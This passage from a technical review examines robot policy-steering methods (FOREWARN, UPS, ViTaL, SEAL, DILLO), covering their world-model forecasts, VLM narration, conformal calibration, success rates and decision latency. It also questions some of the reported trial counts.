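On the cup alone, the score of the VLM without narration fell from 0.85 to 0.15 with the new request, and the classifier's fell from 0.90 to 0.10. A model confused by the new request should score close to the 0.5 or so expected from random guessing, but a score of 0.15 means that the VLM gave nearly the opposite of the right answers. That would happen if it ignored the new request and kept applying the old one. This is plausible because fine-tuning used only one request per task, and an input that never changes carries no information about the answer.

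The experiment shows that fine-tuning a VLM on verdicts for a single request makes it useless for other requests. It doesn't show that narration is the only remedy, because training the same VLM on verdicts for ten different requests might have taught it to take the request into account. Narration still has a practical advantage, since a description of a grasp stays true whatever the user wants, while a verdict has to be redone for each request.

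The experiments also did not test a simpler design. The narrations in the cup task fall into three categories, so a small classifier could label each plan "handle", "rim" or "failure" and pass that label to an ordinary language model along with the request. If this worked as well as FOREWARN, the benefit would come from separating description from judgment, and aligning a large VLM with the world model's latent states would take more compute than necessary.

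Only the requests are new to the system. The world model and the VLM were both trained on demonstrations that include rim grasps of the cup and middle grasps of the bag. The changed wording reverses which familiar outcome is preferable, and working that out takes a short inference, such as that oil makes a handle slippery. The other methods lacked this ability or could not use it, but it is far less than the ability to handle an unfamiliar physical situation. Wu and colleagues came closer to testing that when they changed the objects and backgrounds, but they present those results in a figure and give no success rates in the text. In discussing the paper's limitations, they suggest that better visual features might make the world model less sensitive to distractions in the scene.

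Each task also had only one changed request. Repeating the oily-handle trial shows how reliably the robot copes with different starting positions, but it doesn't test other requests, so the sample for the claim that FOREWARN can follow new requests is effectively three. Yuan and colleagues later ran FOREWARN as a baseline on a cup-placing task, with a different instruction in each trial. It succeeded in 16 of 20 trials with clear instructions and 10 of 20 with ambiguous ones.

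### Ten trials or twenty

The published paper reports 20 trials for each success rate in the steering test, but the numbers fit ten much better. For a rate of 0.3 or 0.7 measured in ten trials, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3 \times 0.7}{10}} \approx 0.14,$$

which matches the errors printed beside the rates. Twenty trials would give 0.10. The rates themselves also go up in steps of 0.1, although 20 trials should produce values such as 0.35 or 0.65 about half the time. Getting none among the twenty rates in the table above would be a coincidence of less than one in 100,000. An earlier version of the paper, which covers only the cup and the bag, has the same rates for these tasks and says that they come from ten trials. None of this is proof, but ten is the safer assumption.

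Each entry is based on only ten trials, so it is a rough estimate. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 0.49 to 0.94, and three in ten with a rate from about 0.11 to 0.60. Even the difference between 0.8 and 0.3 on the cup is therefore not conclusive on its own, and differences of 0.1 or 0.2 are almost no evidence that one method is better than another.

Pooling the three tasks gives more reliable estimates. On the original requests, FOREWARN succeeded in 22 of 30 trials and the base policy in 6, a gain of 53 percentage points with a rough 95% interval from 32 to 75. On the changed requests, FOREWARN succeeded in 21 and the base policy in 12, a gain of 30 points with an interval from about 6 to 54. FOREWARN very probably helps in both cases, but the size of its advantage is quite uncertain on the changed requests, which matter most for the paper's argument.

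### Where the errors arise

In the test with one plan at a time, FOREWARN approved 76% of the plans that would succeed and rejected 89% of those that would fail on the original requests. On the changed requests these figures were 73% and 78%, so it approved more than a fifth of the bad plans. When it chooses among six plans, a wrong rejection does little harm as long as another good plan remains. A wrong approval is worse because the robot may carry out that plan.

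Wu and colleagues then scored each component separately:

| Component | Cup | Bag | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model's forecast | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Narration | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Reasoning, original request | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.93 |
| Reasoning, changed request | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Whole system, original request | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Whole system, changed request | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

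Reasoning about the request is FOREWARN's strongest part, and it barely gets worse when the request changes. VLM-Act did just as well at this, scoring 0.95 on both kinds of request, but only 35% of its narrations were correct, so its reasoning was of little use.

The system reached 0.90 on the original cup request, above the 0.72 expected if every stage had to be right and mistakes at each stage were independent. One reason is that a wrong narration can still lead to the right verdict. If the robot will miss the cup but the VLM describes a rim grasp, the plan is unsuitable for the guest either way. The VLM may also have learned to compensate for some forecast errors, since on the cup its narrations were right more often than the forecasts.

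Wu and colleagues attribute the system's main failures to the world model's imprecise predictions. Their project page shows one such case, in which the model predicted a successful handle grasp but the robot knocked the cup over. The world model has the lowest average of the three components, but it was correct on only one fewer recording than narration, 31 of 40 compared with 32. In the earlier narration test, replacing the forecast with the real future improved accuracy by only three points. These findings would be consistent if many of the errors came from the encoder, which is part of the world model but also processes the real images. In that case, encoding the fingers more clearly would help more than forecasting further or more accurately.

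### Time per decision

FOREWARN takes 3.7 seconds to judge six plans. The world model's forecasts take 0.1 seconds, the six narrations 1.3 and the final choice 2.3. The total excludes the time spent sampling 100 plans and condensing them. The robot therefore waits nearly four seconds before a motion that lasts just over four. That delay is tolerable when the robot decides once before grasping a cup, but it would be far too long for correcting a grasp that has started to slip.

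VLM-Act needs 22.0 seconds, 19.7 of them for the narrations. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to the many more tokens VLM-Act needs for its images. But the difference in numerical precision also affects the comparison, because storing weights in 4 bits saves memory but can slow a model down. So the factor of six doesn't measure only the time saved by using latent states.

The breakdown also shows that taking risk into account would add time mainly for describing the futures in words. Forecasting ten futures for each plan instead of one would add about a second at most, even without running the forecasts in parallel. Describing all sixty futures would take about 13 seconds if the time grew in proportion.

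## Where the method fails and how later systems respond

### No suitable plan, or an unclear request

If a user asks FOREWARN to put a cup "in a bin" and there are two bins, the VLM has to guess which one the user means because it can't request clarification. If the user specifies the left bin but every sampled plan goes to the right one, steering can't satisfy the request. The VLM may answer "none of them", but FOREWARN has no procedure for what the robot should do next. An overconfident VLM may instead choose one of the right-bin plans.

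In July 2026, Yuan and colleagues presented Uncertainty-Aware Policy Steering (UPS), which they built to handle both situations. Two of its three authors, Yilin Wu and Andrea Bajcsy, also worked on FOREWARN. In the UPS tests, suitable plans were often missing. For 10 of 40 clear requests to a real robot, and 9 of 40 in simulation, none of the ten sampled plans placed the object as the user asked.

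UPS uses a world model to forecast the outcomes of ten plans and has a Gemini model describe each forecast. It then groups plans whose descriptions mean the same thing and randomly keeps one from each group, so every option is a plan the policy sampled rather than an average of several. UPS also adds a "none of the above" option.

Next, the VLM lists what the user might have meant and estimates how likely each meaning is. For each meaning, it also estimates how likely each option is to be the right one. UPS combines the estimates:

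$$P(y \mid \text{narrations}, \ell) = \sum_{\theta} P(y \mid \text{narrations}, \theta)\, P(\theta \mid \ell).$$

Here $y$ is an option, $\ell$ is the request and $\theta$ is a possible meaning. Suppose the request is to put a block in the hole on the user's dominant-hand side, and every plan uses the right-hand hole. A VLM asked directly tends to choose that hole very confidently. But if it first accounts for the possibility that the user is left-handed, some probability moves to "none of the above". With invented numbers, say the VLM assigns probability 0.8 to the user being right-handed, and gives the right-hand hole 0.95 if that is true and 0.05 if it isn't. The right-hand hole then gets 0.77 and "none of the above" gets 0.23.

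Yuan and colleagues also tried having the VLM reason step by step about whether the request was ambiguous. With this change, it often misclassified clear requests as ambiguous, and in some versions the robot asked a question nearly every time.

### Deciding when to ask

The VLM's probabilities may still be too high or too low. UPS corrects for this with conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff using cases with known answers. The team collected 80 such cases, half with clear requests and half with ambiguous ones, and marked every correct option at each decision in the task. Each case gets a score:

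$$\kappa = 1 - \min_i \min_{y \in \mathcal{Y}_i^*} P(y \mid x_i).$$

At decision $i$, $x_i$ contains the observation, the narrations and the request, and $\mathcal{Y}_i^*$ is the set of correct options. The score is high if the VLM gave a low probability to any correct option at any decision. For example, if either bin would be fine and the VLM gives them 0.55 and 0.45, the score is $1 - 0.45 = 0.55$.

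Yuan and colleagues allowed an error rate of 15%. With 80 cases, the cutoff $\hat q$ is the score with rank

$$\lceil (80+1) \times 0.85 \rceil = \lceil 68.85 \rceil = 69,$$

counting from the smallest, or the 69/80 quantile. A new case of the same kind is equally likely to take any of the 81 positions among the 80 old scores. Its score is therefore no higher than the 69th with probability of at least 69/81, or 85.2%. The 68th would give only 84.0%, just short of the target.

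For a new request, the prediction set contains every option with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. If the new case's score is no higher than $\hat q$, every correct option passes this test, which is why the set contains all of them at least 85% of the time. The robot then acts on what the set contains:

| Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|
| One plan | Carry it out |
| More than one option | Ask the user, rewrite the request with the answer, and judge again |
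| Only "none of the above" | Ask a person to take over and correct the motion |

UPS uses the corrections to train a small extra model that adjusts the base policy's commands. In later runs, it applies this model to at most half of the ten samples and leaves the others unchanged, so that the robot doesn't lose its old behaviors. The team then recalibrates the verifier. This training goes beyond steering, because the robot learns motions that its original policy could not produce.

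The cutoff can also exclude plausible options. In Yuan and colleagues' calibration data, nearly all scores were between 0.5 and 0.7 in the ambiguous cases and below 0.5 in the others. The 69th smallest score must therefore be between 0.5 and 0.7, so the minimum probability an option needs to enter the set is between 0.3 and 0.5. If that minimum is 0.4, three equally plausible bins would each get about 0.33 and the set would be empty. The paper doesn't specify what the robot should do in that case. The robot would also use the right-hand hole for the left-handed user, because "none of the above", at 0.23, would not enter the set. The 85% guarantee doesn't rule out such failures, since it covers only new cases that resemble the calibration cases, and the ambiguous ones there had two possible answers.

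### What asking questions gained

The team tested UPS on a real robot that put a cup in one of two bins or a block in one of two holes. In simulation, the robot put a nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. Each success rate comes from 20 trials:

| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Block, clear | Block, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 35% | 35% | 30% | 30% | 45% | 25% |
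| FOREWARN | 80% | 50% | 65% | 40% | 65% | 25% |
| UPS with questions | 85% | 65% | 70% | 55% | 60% | 55% |
| UPS with questions and corrections | 90% | 80% | 75% | 70% | 70% | 65% |

Asking questions made almost no difference on clear requests. Across the three tasks, FOREWARN succeeded in 42 of 60 trials and UPS with questions in 43. On ambiguous requests, FOREWARN succeeded in 23 of 60 and UPS in 35, a gain of 20 percentage points with a rough 95% interval from 2 to 38. In simulation, FOREWARN did no better than the base policy on ambiguous requests. This is unsurprising, since the verifier can't tell which side the user wants if the request doesn't mention one. UPS gets the missing information by asking the user, which explains much of its advantage.

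Yuan and colleagues let FOREWARN answer "an option not listed here", so its failures here did not come from a prompt that forced a choice. Their version also differs slightly from the 2025 system. It still selects from narrations, but it appears to use Gemini instead of the fine-tuned Llama model.

With corrections, UPS averaged 85% on the cup task, which Yuan and colleagues take as support for their guarantee. But the guarantee covers the prediction set, not task success. A verifier that put every option in the set would satisfy it, and the robot would ask a question every time. The 85% is also an average over the mix of requests, so the rate could be higher on clear requests and lower on ambiguous ones. On the cup task, the test requests came from the same list of sentences as the calibration requests, so the result is weak evidence of how UPS would perform on new wordings.

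UPS did reduce the physical help people had to give. On the cup task, people using UPS intervened in 6% of time steps, counting each question as one step, compared with 10% when a person watched and took over at will. The figure was 16% when disagreement between several copies of the policy triggered requests for help. The 10% doesn't include the effort of watching the robot the whole time, which UPS doesn't require.

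### Forecasts that turn out wrong

UPS assumes that the world model's forecasts are right and that the narrations describe them correctly. It would therefore not catch the failure on Wu and colleagues' project page, where the world model predicted a secure grasp but the cup toppled. A VLM could describe that forecast accurately and choose the best option on the list with well-calibrated confidence, and the cup would still fall. Yuan and colleagues leave the world model's own uncertainty to future work.

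Some forecasts fail because the cameras don't show what matters. When a robot carries a pipette, for example, the images may not show whether its grip is about to squeeze out the liquid. *Inference-time Policy Steering via Vision and Touch* (Wu, Si and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with ViTaL, a steering system that adds a touch sensor on one fingertip. The sensor records how a soft surface deforms on contact, and the world model predicts these recordings along with the camera images.

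ViTaL uses the cameras to choose a behavior and touch to refine it. It samples ten plans of 16 commands and forecasts their outcomes. A VLM trained to judge robot progress then compares the forecast images with the goal, such as moving liquid to the blue cup. ViTaL takes the first eight commands of the best plan, adds a little noise, and removes it again in four steps. At each step it nudges the commands toward a better predicted contact, using the score

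$$R^{\tau} = \cos\left(\hat z^{\tau}, E(\ell^{\tau})\right).$$

Here $\hat z^{\tau}$ is the predicted touch in latent form, $\ell^{\tau}$ is a short description such as "grasp lightly", and $E$ turns the description into a vector that can be compared with $\hat z^{\tau}$. The score is highest when the two vectors point in the same direction. The robot can therefore carry out a motion that the policy did not propose, but the changes are small, so ViTaL still needs at least one of the proposed plans to go to the right cup.

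The robot carries out those eight commands, takes new camera and touch readings, and makes a new forecast, so early errors have much less time to grow than in FOREWARN's 64-step forecasts. ViTaL also uses image and touch encoders that other teams trained on large datasets, and it gives its world model 196 patches per camera image, whereas FOREWARN compresses both cameras' views into 544 numbers. If much of FOREWARN's error came from losing the details of finger contact, the change in image encoding may matter as much as the addition of touch, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

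Wu and colleagues tested ViTaL on wiping marks off a board, moving liquid with a pipette, and inserting a peg with about a millimeter of clearance. They also trained a second base policy that receives the touch recordings directly. The success rates, from 20 trials each, were:

| Task | Camera policy | Camera policy with ViTaL | Touch policy | Touch policy with ViTaL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wiping | 30% | 90% | 30% | 70% |
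| Pipette | 30% | 75% | 70% | 80% |
| Insertion | 40% | 80% | 60% | 70% |

ViTaL steers by both vision and touch, and it beat steering by either one alone by at least 33 percentage points. With vision alone, the robot often reached the right place but left marks on the board or spilled liquid. Touch alone improved the contact but not the choice of target. On the pipette task, however, a policy given touch during training reached 70%, close to the 75% with steering. The evidence for steering is strongest on the wiping task, where giving the policy touch as an input didn't help.

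ViTaL worked worse with the touch policy than with the camera policy on two of the three tasks. Wu and colleagues suggest that the touch policy sometimes overfits and proposes a narrower range of motions, which would leave fewer distinct options to choose from during steering. Each result comes from 20 trials, so the differences could also be due to chance. The team still lists compounding forecast errors as a limitation, especially for subtle contact.

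### Reading the forecasts

In the FOREWARN experiments, GPT-4o described robot images poorly, which supported the case for latent alignment. But later systems by some of the same researchers went back to giving images to general-purpose models.

*Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents SEAL, a system that steers a vision-language-action model (VLA). A VLA is a single large model that turns images and instructions into robot commands. The one SEAL steers first writes down its next step, such as picking up the soup, but the robot may then grasp the cream cheese instead. SEAL samples ten ways of carrying out the step, simulates them, and uses GPT-4o to check whether the final images show that the robot has completed it.

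With the largest of three training sets, SEAL raised the success rate on familiar tasks from 89% to 97%. On 13 tasks that combined familiar skills in new ways, it raised the rate from 38% to 53%, with 50 trials per task. With the smallest training set, the success rate on new combinations was 16% with SEAL and 18% without steering. This fits the idea that selection helps only when the policy sometimes gets the task right.

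GPT-4o had an easier task here, so its better results don't show that it had learned to detect contact. Checking whether a can of soup is in the gripper is easier than describing where the fingers touch a bag of chips. GPT-4o also had an image of the starting scene to compare with the result, and its prompt took it through the comparison step by step. Wu and colleagues report that it still made mistakes about contact between the gripper and objects, and about objects hidden behind others. SEAL also had nearly perfect forecasts because it ran each plan in a copy of the simulator used for testing. A real robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings.

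UPS uses a newer Gemini model, without fine-tuning, to read forecasts from a learned world model, but Yuan and colleagues had to tell Gemini what to look for. In their prompt for the cup task, a grasp counts as successful if the wrist camera shows only part of the cup's round edge, and as a failure if the full circle is visible. The prompt also includes example images with the correct answers. This takes far less work than labeling hundreds of recordings, but someone must still find a reliable visual cue for each task. The later experiments show that this approach is practical, but they don't test whether it is more accurate than latent alignment on the same recordings.

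ViTaL likewise turns its visual forecasts back into images for a VLM, but it scores touch directly in latent space. This doesn't require training a language model to interpret touch, because the touch encoder had already been trained to link contact patterns with words. The system can also use a direct score to work out how to change the commands to improve contact, which it can't do with a sentence chosen from a list.

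SEAL, UPS and ViTaL all keep FOREWARN's separation of prediction from judgment. Only UPS keeps the narration, comparing outcomes described in text, while SEAL uses a yes-or-no answer and ViTaL calculates scores. None of the three uses latent alignment. It was a reasonable way to handle how poorly models read images in early 2025, but better general models have made it less necessary for pictures.

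### Waiting for the verdict

To save time, a separate group uses a technique closer to latent alignment. In *Describe-Then-Act*, Pappa, Romani and colleagues (2026) present DILLO, which does not simulate future images. They argue that a policy's internal representation of the scene, combined with its planned commands, already contains enough information to predict whether the plan will work. Learned layers convert both into inputs for a small language model, which describes the outcome and gives a positive or negative verdict. As in FOREWARN, the team fine-tunes the language model with low-rank adaptation. During training, a larger VLM with access to what happened in the simulator supplies the correct descriptions and verdicts.

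The reported times cover different amounts of work:

| System | Time | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| FOREWARN | 3.7 seconds | Judging six plans before a motion of about four seconds |
| SEAL | 0.35 seconds | Average per step with ten candidates |
| ViTaL | 0.47 seconds | Choosing and refining the next eight commands |
| DILLO | 0.26 seconds | One full round of checking and correction |

SEAL's average time per step makes it look much faster than it would be on a real robot. Each GPT-4o query takes 7 to 10 seconds, but it runs in the background while the simulator continues with the other candidates, and the average spreads that time over many steps. SEAL also accepts the first plan that GPT-4o approves instead of waiting for all ten, which saves time but can miss a better plan. A real robot would still have to wait for that first approval before moving, probably longer than FOREWARN does.

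ViTaL's delay is short but recurs every eight commands. At FOREWARN's rate of 15 commands per second, eight commands would take 0.53 seconds, so a robot that paused for each delay would spend nearly half its time waiting. Almost half of ViTaL's delay comes from the VLM that evaluates the images.

Pappa and colleagues describe DILLO as about 14 times faster than visual baselines, citing FOREWARN. That figure matches FOREWARN's published 3.7 seconds divided by DILLO's 0.26 seconds, so it may compare different tasks and hardware, and it is not evidence that an outside group reproduced FOREWARN. DILLO's results do independently support checking plans before acting, since it raised success in simulated tasks by an average of 9.3 percentage points.

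DILLO gains speed by giving up some alignment with the user's wishes. Its verdict depends on whether a plan advances the task as defined in the training data, so a warning about an oily handle may not change it. FOREWARN's success classifier had the same weakness. Another model could in principle check DILLO's descriptions against the user's wishes, but this would add time. The policy's internal representation may also omit details that never affected its training, such as whether the cup contains water. If DILLO rejects every plan, the robot carries out one anyway to avoid stalling, whereas UPS would ask for help.
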